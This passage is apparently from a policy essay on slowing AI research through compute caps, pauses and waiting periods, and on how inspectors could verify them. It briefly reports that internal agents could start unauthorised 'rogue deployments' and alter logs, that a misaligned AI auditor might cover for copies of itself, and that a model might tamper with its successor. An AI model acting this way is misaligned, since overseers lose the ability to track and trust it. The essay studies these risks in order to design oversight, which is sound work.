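A month of slowdown that comes late can still be wasted or even do harm. While a developer holds a nearly dangerous model, spies can steal it and criminals can misuse it. Preparation at one level of capability also brings diminishing returns, so Calero would at some point let capabilities rise before slowing them again. No one can tell exactly where a window begins or ends, and he thinks the boundaries are gradual.

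Gan's economic model suggests doing a good part of the safety work early, because safety research builds up knowledge that reduces later danger. If full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving extra compute from customers to safety research early lowers the chance to 51% without delaying any capability. The best rule he tested that also cut capabilities research did at most one percentage point better, so nearly all of the benefit in the model comes from the safety research rather than the delay. Someone who expects later AI assistants to transform safety research would value the delay more.

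### Short pauses and overhang

Suppose AI will enter a critical window in 12 months and leave it 6 months later. A six-month pause today would delay both dates by six months, so the window would still last six months. Calero describes this as shifting the capability curve without stretching it. If developers instead worked at half speed inside the window, it would last 12 months and end on the same date as it would after the pause.

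The pause could shorten the window because of overhang. While a pause stops large training runs, manufacturers keep improving chips and researchers keep finding better methods. When the pause ends, a training run produces a better model than one of the same cost did before, which attracts money for larger runs. Capabilities then rise faster than they would have without the pause, though they don't fully catch up to the level they would have reached. If they rise 1.5 times as fast during the window, it lasts four months instead of six.

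The damage is greatest when the pause is long or severe and ends just before the window. If the window is still far off, the overhang has time to disappear and the pause makes little difference either way. Leicht also considers it a blunder to halt AI and resume later in a worse position, and finds an adjustable pace more promising. The objection is weaker against a pause for repairs, such as OpenAI's in September, because the better security remains after training restarts.

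Compute caps build up an overhang too. Under the AI Futures Project's floors, a developer with 100 units of compute may use 5 for capabilities. If its total doubles to 200 before the government lifts the rule, that allowance rises to 10. Once the rule is lifted, the developer could return almost immediately to its old share of 60%, or 120 units, which is a 12-fold jump. With a fixed cap of 5 units, the jump would be 24-fold.

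The AI Futures Project worries about this mainly for international agreements, which could last for years. If one collapsed, countries could move all the compute they had kept out of capabilities research back into it, causing a very fast takeoff. The project's *AI 2040* plan therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", a mechanism named after nuclear deterrence.

Overhang also makes a limit harder to enforce while the limit is in place. As the forbidden capabilities become cheaper to reach, more companies and countries can afford them, and each has more to gain by breaking the rule. Calero thinks governments can avoid this either by letting capabilities rise faster or by restricting chip production and research directly, though he expects the restrictions to be very costly.

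He also gives reasons why the overhang might stay small. Chip manufacturers improve partly by producing in volume, so a five-year cap could slow hardware progress by reducing demand. The industry is already short of compute, so demand may never fall below supply. A slowdown, unlike a pause, also lets capabilities rise and use up some of the overhang. Progress might also level off by itself before the cap ends. Calero isn't confident about predicting these effects, since they depend on the economics of the chip industry.

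Customer floors weaken the first of these effects, because they keep demand for chips high. The shortage of compute is also only partly reassuring, since a developer can move chips from serving customers back to research when the rule ends. But a cap on all research compute should leave a smaller overhang in methods than a pause on training runs, because it also restricts the experiments that produce better methods.

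### What the AI Futures Project projects

The AI Futures Project projected the effect of the floors with the AI Futures Model, its simulation of how AI speeds up its own development. The projections assume that the floors begin when AI reaches Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. They also include the assumed leak from safety research. Each projection uses the median assumptions of either Daniel Kokotajlo or Eli Lifland, so the results show central cases and leave out most of the uncertainty.

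In these projections, most of the time gained from the floors comes at relatively low capability levels. The group considers this a serious weakness because it would prefer to gain time late in an intelligence explosion, when moving too fast is riskier and the available AIs are more useful for alignment and governance.

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a similar rule, which would cap capabilities work at 15% of a developer's compute from January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. The developer in their example uses 66% of its compute for capabilities, so it would have to cut that compute 4.4-fold. They think a year is "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up a more durable regime.

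The estimate of a year is almost three times the 126 days that Gould and Bostock estimated for a 60-day waiting period, but the two estimates concern different milestones.

The one-year estimate could be wrong by a lot, because recent events have also exposed the limits of the group's modelling. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's study of Anthropic that AI is now progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive set of assumptions gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. The group looked for the error but reached no strong conclusion about it.

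### Why a share helps early and an age rule helps late

Capping internal research at a constant share of compute slows every stage of progress by roughly the same factor, so it adds the most time to the longest stages. If progress is accelerating, those are the early stages. The nine-month rule instead holds research back more as progress speeds up.

As a simplified comparison, suppose each new level of capability doubles the speed of AI research. With no limits, the first step up takes eight months, the second four, the third two and the fourth one. One developer has a compute cap that halves its research speed throughout. Another must wait nine months after finishing a model before using it for research, but starts with a model that is already old enough to use.

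| Step | No limit | Cap that halves research speed | Nine-month rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 months | 16 months | 8 months |
| Second | 4 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| Third | 2 months | 4 months | 4.5 months |
| Fourth | 1 month | 2 months | 4 months |
| Total | 15 months | 30 months | 24.5 months |

Under the nine-month rule, the developer completes the first step in month 8 but can't use the resulting model for research until month 17. It does the whole second step with its original model. By the fourth step, it works at a quarter of the speed it would have reached with no limit.

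The cap adds 15 months in total, 12 of them in the first two steps and 3 in the last two. The nine-month rule adds only 9.5 months, but 5.5 of them come in the last two steps. A real cap might not slow every step equally, because its effect depends on how easily AI labour can replace experiments.

Slowing down early has some advantages. For example, the AI Futures Project notes that if developers are bad at preventing theft and distillation, staying longer at lower capability levels gives competitors less to copy.

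### How a fixed cap erodes

Suppose a cap cuts a developer's research compute from 100 units to 10, and every year better methods triple what each unit can achieve. After one year, the 10 units do the work that 30 did before. After two years they do the work of 90, and after about 2.1 years they match the original 100.

The cap would still slow the developer at that point, because 100 units with the new methods would achieve ten times as much as the 10 units it allows. But if the regulator chose 10 units because research with 100 looked too dangerous, the developer would again be doing as much research as the regulator wanted to prevent.

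The assumption that efficiency triples each year may be too low. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates, the higher of which is a tenfold improvement each year. At that rate, a tenfold cut in compute would last only one year. An older projection from CNAS, a Washington think tank, is that the cost of training a model of a given ability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or about fourfold a year. That figure includes cheaper hardware, so it applies best to a cap on spending. At that rate, a tenfold cut in spending would last about 20 months.

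However, the cap also slows the research that makes methods more efficient. A tenfold cut leaves that research at 32% of its former speed under the square-root rule, or 14% in the model with equal weights on labour and experiments. The time needed to make up for the cut would then be much longer:

| Efficiency growth before the cap | Growth continues at full speed | Growth slows to 32% | Growth slows to 14% |
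|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 2.1 years | 6.6 years | 15 years |
| 10 times a year | 1 year | 3.2 years | 7 years |

The two slower cases probably overstate how long a cap would slow a developer down. They assume that the developer relies only on its own research, but it would also learn from universities and from companies outside the cap. Its own research would speed up again as each unit of compute became more productive.

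*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the same connection by assuming that compute, not labour, limits algorithmic progress, so slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. But this assumption rules out an explosion driven by software alone, so the model would stop being accurate if one began.

A cap set as a share of the developer's compute weakens faster than a fixed cap, because the developer's stock of chips also grows. If efficiency triples each year and the number of chips grows 3.3-fold, effective research compute grows about tenfold a year. That growth would offset a tenfold cut in the share in about a year, unless the cap slowed efficiency gains.

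### Ways to adjust a cap

A regulator could set a schedule in advance for lowering the cap. If efficiency triples every year, the cap would have to fall by two-thirds every year to hold effective research compute steady, from 10 units to 3.3 and then to 1.1. Even if the regulator let effective research compute double each year, the cap would have to fall by a third annually.

Calero would instead let the cap rise. If it rose by 50% a year while efficiency tripled, effective research compute would grow 4.5-fold a year. He intends some growth, because it releases the overhang, but a rising cap could easily permit more than the regulator expects.

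He also suggests that governments forecast progress and set a schedule for tightening or loosening the limits, which would apply unless someone overrides it. This avoids waiting for a slow decision, but it relies on the forecast being accurate. A schedule based on the AI Futures Project's August forecasts would have needed changing by November.

The regulator could instead set the cap based on measured capability, as the AI Futures Project proposes for its floors. It would need scores for internal models too, though it wouldn't have to know how quickly efficiency was improving, because it would see faster progress if the cap became less effective. But it would discover the problem only after the better models existed.

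It is also difficult to choose the measure that triggers a tighter cap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths Naam derives from benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If a law tightened the cap once benchmark scores implied that AI could complete tasks that take a person 40 hours, then by OpenAI's internal measure the tighter cap would take effect when AI could complete real research tasks of little more than an hour.

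Calero's fastest option is an automatic circuit-breaker, which would impose a limit as soon as a measure passed a set threshold. He doesn't think any single measure is best for detecting an intelligence explosion driven by software. He would look at how much AI multiplies researchers' productivity, the share of compute that goes to internal AI research, and the growth of benchmark scores. The rule would also need a way to combine them. If any one measure could trip the breaker, false alarms would be more likely, but if all of them had to pass their thresholds, the limit might come too late.

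Thresholds could also help people with different forecasts agree on a law. IFP points out that part of the dispute over pacing comes from different predictions about how much AI will speed up research. Someone who doesn't expect research to speed up much can accept a limit that applies only if it does.

### Two thresholds for automated research

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) proposes two thresholds from a two-day workshop with 20 experts. The thresholds are deadlines for safeguards, but they show how hard it would be to write a trigger for a compute cap.

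A developer reaches Threshold One when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. It has passed this point if it would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents in its software research than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. By then, it should thoroughly understand how its models are trained and tested and be able to detect agents that seriously misuse compute.

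Developers may already have passed the threshold at which giving up AI would reduce output more than laying off half the staff. If AI multiplies every employee's output by the same factor, the threshold is a factor of two. The median guess in Anthropic's March poll was four, so Anthropic was below the threshold only if the true factor was less than half that. A regulator would want better evidence than a poll, such as controlled trials in which some employees work without AI.

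Threshold Two concerns the danger more directly. A developer reaches it when AI agents could rapidly improve themselves or other AIs to catastrophic capabilities, with little compute and little human help. Clymer and colleagues spell out each part:

- "Rapidly" means within about a year.
- "Catastrophic capabilities" are enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.
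- "Little compute" means less than 100 times what frontier developers use for training at the time.
- "Little human help" means no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills could provide.

By this point, developers should quickly tell their governments about any new catastrophic risks and be able to protect their software from well-funded attackers and from their own AIs.

Threshold Two depends on how far AI could improve over the next year, so nobody could check it by testing a model's present abilities. Clymer and colleagues propose no metric for it because a developer can't be confident whether a gradual trend will continue or fade. They describe both thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". They estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, about twice the delay that Dean and Larsen expect from a 15% cap.

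### Starting now or waiting for automated coding

In August, everyone at the AI Futures Project agreed that aggressive pacing should begin at about the Automated Coder milestone. Their median dates for that milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030. Some thought starting immediately was clearly good, while others thought it was neutral or only slightly good.

Starting the cap early lengthens the period before AI automates coding more than the period after. It could also use up some of the American lead over China before the most dangerous period, although the United States could also lose that lead to theft if it races ahead with poor security.

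Waiting is also risky because the government could change its mind before the milestone arrives, or people could argue for months about whether AI had reached it. In the earlier example of accelerating progress, the last two steps together take only three months without a limit, so a three-month argument that began after the second step would use up all of that time. Starting early would also set a precedent and give officials and auditors practice.

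By November the group had become much more worried. Lifland wrote that companies should begin pacing "as soon as possible". Lifland and colleagues all now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless a deliberate slowdown prevents it. One version of their model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives a median date of February 2027, while simpler methods give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The forecasters want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Christiano also wants a pause and, according to Mowshowitz, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

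If these forecasts are right, starting now differs little from starting when AI automates coding. The two dates could be only months apart, and just passing a law may take that long.

Others would prepare for a limit without imposing one yet. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to avoid overregulating in the short term while they build the ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. IFP takes a similar view and cites a simple METR forecast in which AI automates more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. If automation takes that long, a severe cap in January 2027 could use up the American lead years too early.

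Calero sees arguments on both sides. A weak limit would be easier to pass now, and officials could tighten or relax it as evidence came in. But a government with the power to slow AI might use it even when another policy would work better.

Even in August, the AI Futures Project agreed on an immediate trial of moderate pacing. Its preferred version reserves 5–20% of compute for published safety research. The trial would give auditors practice and sacrifice fairly little if automation is still years away. But it would also leave developers with most of their research compute, so the government would have to tighten the limit within months if the November forecasts are right.

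## Whether a cap is easier to enforce and verify than a stop

A limit that officials can tighten within months is useful only if somebody can check that developers obey it. Inspectors would have to check very different things under a cap than under a stop, and the damage from missing a violation would also differ greatly.

### What an inspector has to establish

Under a ban on AI in AI research, an inspector has to establish that no model did such research anywhere in the company. It is hard to prove that something never happened, and harder when the developer can still legally run models for customers, safety tests and its finance department. An agent that edits training code looks much like one that fixes the billing system, so the inspector would have to look at the work itself to tell them apart.

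The AI Futures Project's customer-only pause is also a stop, but a much easier one to check, because the inspector never has to decide what counts as AI research.

To verify a compute cap, an inspector needs a list of every chip the developer owns or rents, and a record of uses that adds up to the total compute. The inspector also needs a definition of research compute, and the proposed caps define it differently. The inspector doesn't need to know which model did a job, or whether a person or an agent designed it.

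A copy limit requires a running count instead of a monthly total, because an agent can start fifty helpers and close them within minutes. To check a waiting period, the inspector has to know which model did each research job. annawang's filed hashes would identify the model, but someone would still have to decide which jobs were research. The AI Futures Project thinks this "seems doable with some iteration". A task rule is the hardest to check, because the inspector has to know what the work was for, and the same code can serve both safety and capabilities.

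| Rule | What the inspector must establish | Effect of a small gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI in AI research | No model did AI research anywhere | One hidden agent breaks the rule |
| Customer-only pause | Every chip served a real customer or stood idle | A little research continues |
| Compute cap | All compute is in the accounts, and research is under the limit | Research slightly exceeds the limit |
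| Copy limit | The number of copies running at any moment | A few extra copies run |
| Waiting period | Which model did each research job | One early use breaks the rule |
| Task rule | The purpose of each job | One mislabelled job breaks the rule |

A ban on research agents is simpler to write than a cap but harder to check. Calero argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that caps may be easier to monitor than other policies because they limit a physical quantity. He concedes that total research compute is harder to police than a single training run, since a developer spreads it over many experiments and other jobs.

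### How much a small error matters

Suppose the developer's records leave out 1% of the chips in the cluster of about 50,000 H100s that could run a million copies. If all the missing chips do research, a cap at 20% of compute becomes, in effect, a cap at about 21%. Under a ban, using those 500 chips for research would be a flagrant violation, because they could run about 10,000 research agents, roughly one for every person who works at the frontier developers.

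A small amount of secret AI use might not speed up research much, though. In the earlier example, agents supplied nine units of research labour and people supplied one. If the developer secretly kept 1% of those agents, its labour would rise from 1 unit to 1.09 and, under the square-root rule, its research on better methods would go about 4% faster. A regulator could ignore this if it only wanted to slow progress, but not if it feared that a model would tamper with its successor.

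An accounting error also matters more under a tighter cap. If the accounts omit 2 of a developer's 100 units of compute, research could exceed a 20-unit cap by 10%, but a 5-unit cap by 40%. A cap near zero is almost as hard to enforce as a stop.

Inspectors who can't check every job could check a random sample. If one job in 1,000 violates a ban, a sample of 1,000 jobs has a 63% chance of including a violation, and a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance. If only one job in 100,000 violates it, inspectors would need to check about 300,000 jobs for a 95% chance. Under a cap, they could start with the largest jobs, because small ones add much to the total only if there are very many of them. Both methods miss jobs that don't appear in the records.

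### Company records and subtraction

The easiest evidence to collect is the compute records that AI companies already keep. Calero points out that companies have to track their compute carefully for their own purposes, so a regulator could rely on the same systems. Dean and Larsen's proposal would turn such records into regular disclosures.

An auditor can check the records against the hardware. A cluster of 10,000 chips supplies 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the job logs, including idle time, account for only 6.9 million, then 300,000 chip-hours are missing, the equivalent of about 417 chips running all month. The developer would have to explain the difference. The auditor could also compare the list of chips with purchase records, cloud invoices and electricity bills, which are harder to falsify because other companies hold copies.

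Missing hours wouldn't always mean that the company had lied. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. A chief executive could therefore sincerely but wrongly tell an inspector that no agents were doing research. Complete accounts give the auditor a chance to notice such a deployment, unless the agents can also alter the logs. A regulator would need the same accounts to detect one under a ban.

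Calero also suggests a rough check on research compute: subtract customer inference from the company's total capacity. This works reasonably well when research uses a large share of the compute. Suppose an auditor knows a total of 100 units to within 2% and customer inference of 70 units to within 5%. That leaves 30 units, with a likely error of about 4 if the two errors are independent. If customers use 95 units, the remainder is 5 and the likely error is also about 5, so the check is almost useless. The remainder also includes safety research, monitoring and idle chips. Subtraction could therefore expose a developer that ignored a moderate cap, but it couldn't enforce the AI Futures Project's 5% cap.

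### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator can ask a company to explain inconsistent figures. Amodei calls such evaluators the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Their job would include reporting incidents, examining training processes as well as finished models, and checking that the company keeps its safety commitments.

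Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

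Lorica notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models during its study of research acceleration. Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from the published report. METR could tell readers when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the missing evidence, and it published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

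These restrictions would undermine a compute cap less than a judgement about risk. An evaluator could publish whether a company stayed under its cap without revealing the details of the company's experiments. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator to add up and classify the compute, but a second auditor could repeat that work. METR's conclusion about research acceleration was harder for outsiders to assess because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

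METR has shown that it will disagree with a company that gives it access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR had seen a private version of the report and a good deal of other confidential data.

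Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from auditing Anthropic under the independence rules for accountants.

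The problem of authority seems to me the most serious, but a law could fix it, as banking law does for bank supervisors.

 

A cap might take fewer people to enforce than a ban. Six people couldn't read the work of thousands of agents to enforce a ban, but they might be able to reconcile a company's compute accounts, especially with software to help.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic, whose chief executive proposed this plan, is currently leading the AI race. A leading company has an interest in rules that keep its rivals behind, which is a reason for the government to choose the evaluators and set the cap, whichever company first suggested them.

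Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control, so an auditor has no agreed standard to apply. This is a strong objection to a legal limit on risk, but a much weaker one to a compute cap. Engineers already know how to count chip-hours, though they would still argue about which hours were spent on research.

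Evaluators could also leak what they learn. In an August security update, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March, and in May had systematically probed its infrastructure and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a system that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but considers both incidents near-misses. An organisation that holds the research secrets of several frontier developers would be a tempting target for a foreign government.

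### Whistleblowers and AI auditors

The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers might be enough to verify compute shares if the government is willing to impose harsh penalties. The penalties have to be large because cheating may be very profitable. If a company expects to gain $1 billion from breaking the rule and has a 20% chance of getting caught, the fine must exceed $5 billion to deter it. The group would still prefer auditors with extensive internal access.

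Whistleblowers could help enforce a cap better than a ban on internal AI use, because they are more useful against large violations than small ones. A developer can't move a fifth of its chips into secret research without the help of many engineers, any of whom might report it, but one researcher running a forbidden agent alone may have no witnesses.

AI could also help with the auditing. The AI Futures Project points out that a company can shut down an AI auditor and wipe its memory after it has read confidential files, which the company can't do with a human inspector. METR has already made limited use of AI in its study of Anthropic, mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny.

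An AI that could read every agent's logs would make a ban or a task rule far more practical, because the number of jobs would be less of an obstacle. But the auditor may be untrustworthy if the developer supplies it. The developer could train it to overlook violations, and a misaligned model might cover for copies of itself. A regulator could reduce both problems by using a model from a different company and having people check a sample of its decisions. AI auditors with legal authority are still only a proposal.

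### Secure chips, network taps and meters

Technical checks would let an inspector rely less on the company's word. One such check, attestation, uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that the chip's owner can't easily alter. The chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The inspector can then confirm that a genuine chip is running an approved program.

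Nvidia's recent data-centre chips support attestation, but no regulator uses it to enforce a limit on AI research. Attestation would suit a waiting period, since it could show which model a chip was running. It would be less useful for a ban on research agents, because an approved model could still be used for banned research. The auditor would also need a full list of chips, since some might never report.

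A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A developer could use one to prove that the entries in an encrypted ledger add up to less than its cap, without revealing any individual experiment. The proof wouldn't show that the entries were accurate. The AI Futures Project thinks that a company would struggle to defeat either method without physically tampering with its own data centres, and that such tampering is unlikely.

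Network taps copy or measure the traffic between machines. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, while a model that serves customers needs heavy traffic only within small groups of chips. A tap could reveal a large training run from the amount of traffic alone. But research agents and the practice attempts in reinforcement learning produce much the same traffic as customers' agents. Inspectors would have to read the contents of the traffic to tell them apart, which could expose customers' private conversations. The AI Futures Project thinks technical measures may reduce this problem.

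Aguirre proposes metered chips that would stop working without a new licence. They fit a compute cap better than any other rule, because metering doesn't depend on what the computation is for. They could also enforce a complete shutdown if the regulator issued no licences, but they couldn't enforce a ban on research agents alone. A meter that covers only new chips would also leave out the millions already in use.

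| Method | Status in December 2026 | Rule it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| Company compute records | Exist inside companies | Compute cap |
| Capacity minus customer inference | Possible now as a rough check | Moderate compute cap |
| Embedded evaluators | Working at Anthropic, with access that the company grants | Compute cap, waiting period |
| Whistleblowers | Some legal protection in California | Any rule, against large violations |
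| AI auditors | AI helps human evaluators; independent AI auditors are a proposal | Ban, task rule |
| Attestation | Exists on recent chips; its use for pacing is a proposal | Waiting period, customer-only pause |
| Network taps | The equipment exists; its use for pacing is a proposal | Limits on training |
| Metered chips | Proposal | Compute cap, complete shutdown |

The AI Futures Project expects embedded auditors and government enforcement to be enough for rules within the United States. If so, a cap could start before any of the new hardware is ready.

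### Relabelled work, related companies and bought-in data

The simplest way to evade a compute cap is to record research as customer inference. Calero's limit on single training runs would help against huge runs, but generating synthetic data and practice attempts is much easier to disguise because it really is inference.

An auditor can trace the data in each training run back to its source, since disguised data helps the developer only when it reaches a training run. The auditor can also ask a sample of customers whether they bought the inference recorded in the company's accounts. Neither method would help much against a hidden coding agent, because its output may be a few lines of code that an engineer could claim to have written.

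Adding up the compute of related firms works when they are linked by ownership, but a friendly company with no shared owners is harder to catch. The AI Futures Project's ban on buying AI-generated data covers the most valuable thing such a company could supply. Auditors could also look for payments, or for large customers whose work keeps coming back to the developer, but they might miss an exchange of favours without payment.

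Data bought from suppliers is also hard to check, because nobody can reliably tell AI-written text from human text by reading it. Auditors would need suppliers to document how they produced the data. A developer could then face penalties for using undocumented data, which is easier to prove than that an AI wrote the data.

A ban on AI in research has all these gaps, and staff can also break it with small-scale use outside the company's systems. An engineer could describe a problem to a rival's chatbot on a personal phone, or run an open-weight model on a computer at home. An audit of the developer's chips would not find this. Under a cap, such use would be too small to matter unless the company organised it on a large scale. A regulator could exempt minor use from a ban, but the ban would then be a very low cap.

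### What the law already covers

Existing laws say more about internal use than they used to, but they mostly require companies to assess and report risks. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared the main European and American rules as they stood in January 2026:

| Law | How it covers internal use | What regulators receive |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Covers a company's "own use", but exempts research and development before that point | High-level descriptions of safety processes; detailed model reports only when a model goes on the market |
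| California's SB 53 | Requires companies to assess catastrophic risks from internal use | Confidential summaries every quarter; most serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same as California's, for models with a connection to New York | Confidential summaries every quarter; most serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill | Requires developers to hand over code, data and models on request, but its ban on non-compliant deployment covers only outside release | Whatever officials know to ask for |

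None of these rules caps research compute or bans research agents, and they would give an inspector little help in verifying a cap or a ban. California and New York require companies to review risks before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defines the word. The companies send summaries instead of the underlying data, and Kwon and Casper find no independent way for officials to verify the summaries.

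The laws also work poorly for models that keep changing. Under the European code, a developer has to update its assessment when changes materially undermine its earlier safety case, but the developer decides when that has happened. A company could retrain an internal model every day and treat each change as minor. A compute cap has less of this problem because the compute used in every training job, however small, counts toward the total.

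Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information about internal systems to establish that a law applies, but can't demand that information until they have established that the law applies. New York partly solves this by requiring large developers to register, though the register doesn't list their internal systems. A cap would need a register of chips as well as companies. Kwon and Casper contrast AI with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time.

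California also requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to report concerns, and it protects whistleblowers, but only if they are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules jobs on the cluster would be among the first to notice false accounting of compute, but might not qualify for that protection. New York's law has no equivalent provisions.

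The White House Accord on Super Intelligence may soon put more auditors inside companies. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Donald Trump on September 29. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026), six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

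These auditors could verify compliance with a cap if they get access to compute records. But a company can abandon a voluntary commitment, the weakness Gyges sees in METR's position at Anthropic. The federal law that Amodei proposes would make outside evaluation compulsory. Constantin reports that the law would also require companies to assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or deploy one internally. Congress would have to pass it, and Parekh notes that Democrats take control of both houses in January.

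The government may need congressional approval for a cap too. The AI Futures Project accepts that some of its proposals may need such approval, and that an agency with the power to compel audits may need a new law. A reader who commented on the project's proposal pointed out that no existing federal statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or capability caps.

The reader thinks the government would probably have to rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) or the Defense Production Act, and that nobody has used either to control how fast a technology develops. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that IEEPA doesn't authorise peacetime tariffs, and a court might be just as sceptical of a compute cap based on it. A ban on internal AI use would have the same problem, so the legal uncertainty doesn't favour either policy.

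### Checks between countries

A domestic inspector can get a court order, question employees and follow invoices. An inspector from a rival country may not be able to do any of this, and the government that hosts the data centre may be helping to deceive the inspector. The AI Futures Project expects states to be able to cheat in ways that companies can't, such as by tampering with equipment before it reaches the site. It therefore wants stronger hardware checks, including network taps, for international agreements.

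The hardest problem is "dark compute", chips that a country hides from the other parties to the agreement. Suppose a country declares 100 units of compute and hides 2. If a treaty lets it use 30 units for research, the hidden chips add about 7% to its research compute. If the treaty allows 5 units, they add 40%. If it allows none, the only frontier research in the two countries runs on the hidden chips, and whoever controls them may take the lead. Hidden compute would also become more dangerous as better methods got more out of each chip.

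Ease of verification favours a moderate cap over a stop, as long as a moderate cap is enough to keep research safe. A country that is allowed to continue some research openly gains less from a secret site, and its rival has less to fear from missing one. If even moderate research is too dangerous, each country has to find nearly all of the other's hidden chips under either rule.

Inspectors can verify a complete shutdown without examining a data centre's software or its customers' data, because an idle data centre uses far less electricity than a busy one. The AI Futures Project warns that without preparation, an international agreement might require each country to switch off most of its AI chips for a time. Such a shutdown would be easier to verify than a cap, but it would cut off customers and would not affect any chips that neither side had found.

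With preparation, countries could keep serving customers. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* plan would refit data centres so that they could run models but not train them, for example by removing most of the fast connections that large training runs need. But a data centre that can run a customer's agent can also run a research agent or generate training data. Inspectors would still have to check who was using the models, unless the agreement allowed research agents and limited only training.

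The two sides would also have to agree on inspectors, which the AI Futures Project expects to take longer than appointing them within one country. Publishing all AI research would make checking easier, and the group finds this more attractive under an international agreement than for the United States alone, since every country would have to give up its secrets. To limit dark compute, governments would need to track chips early, because it is easier to record a chip when it leaves the factory than to find it later.

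There may not be time to build all this. *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that the president would have to make critical decisions quickly with whatever is ready, without several years to set up a bureaucracy that understands compute verification. If that happens this winter, the available tools will be company records, a few embedded evaluators and the off switch.
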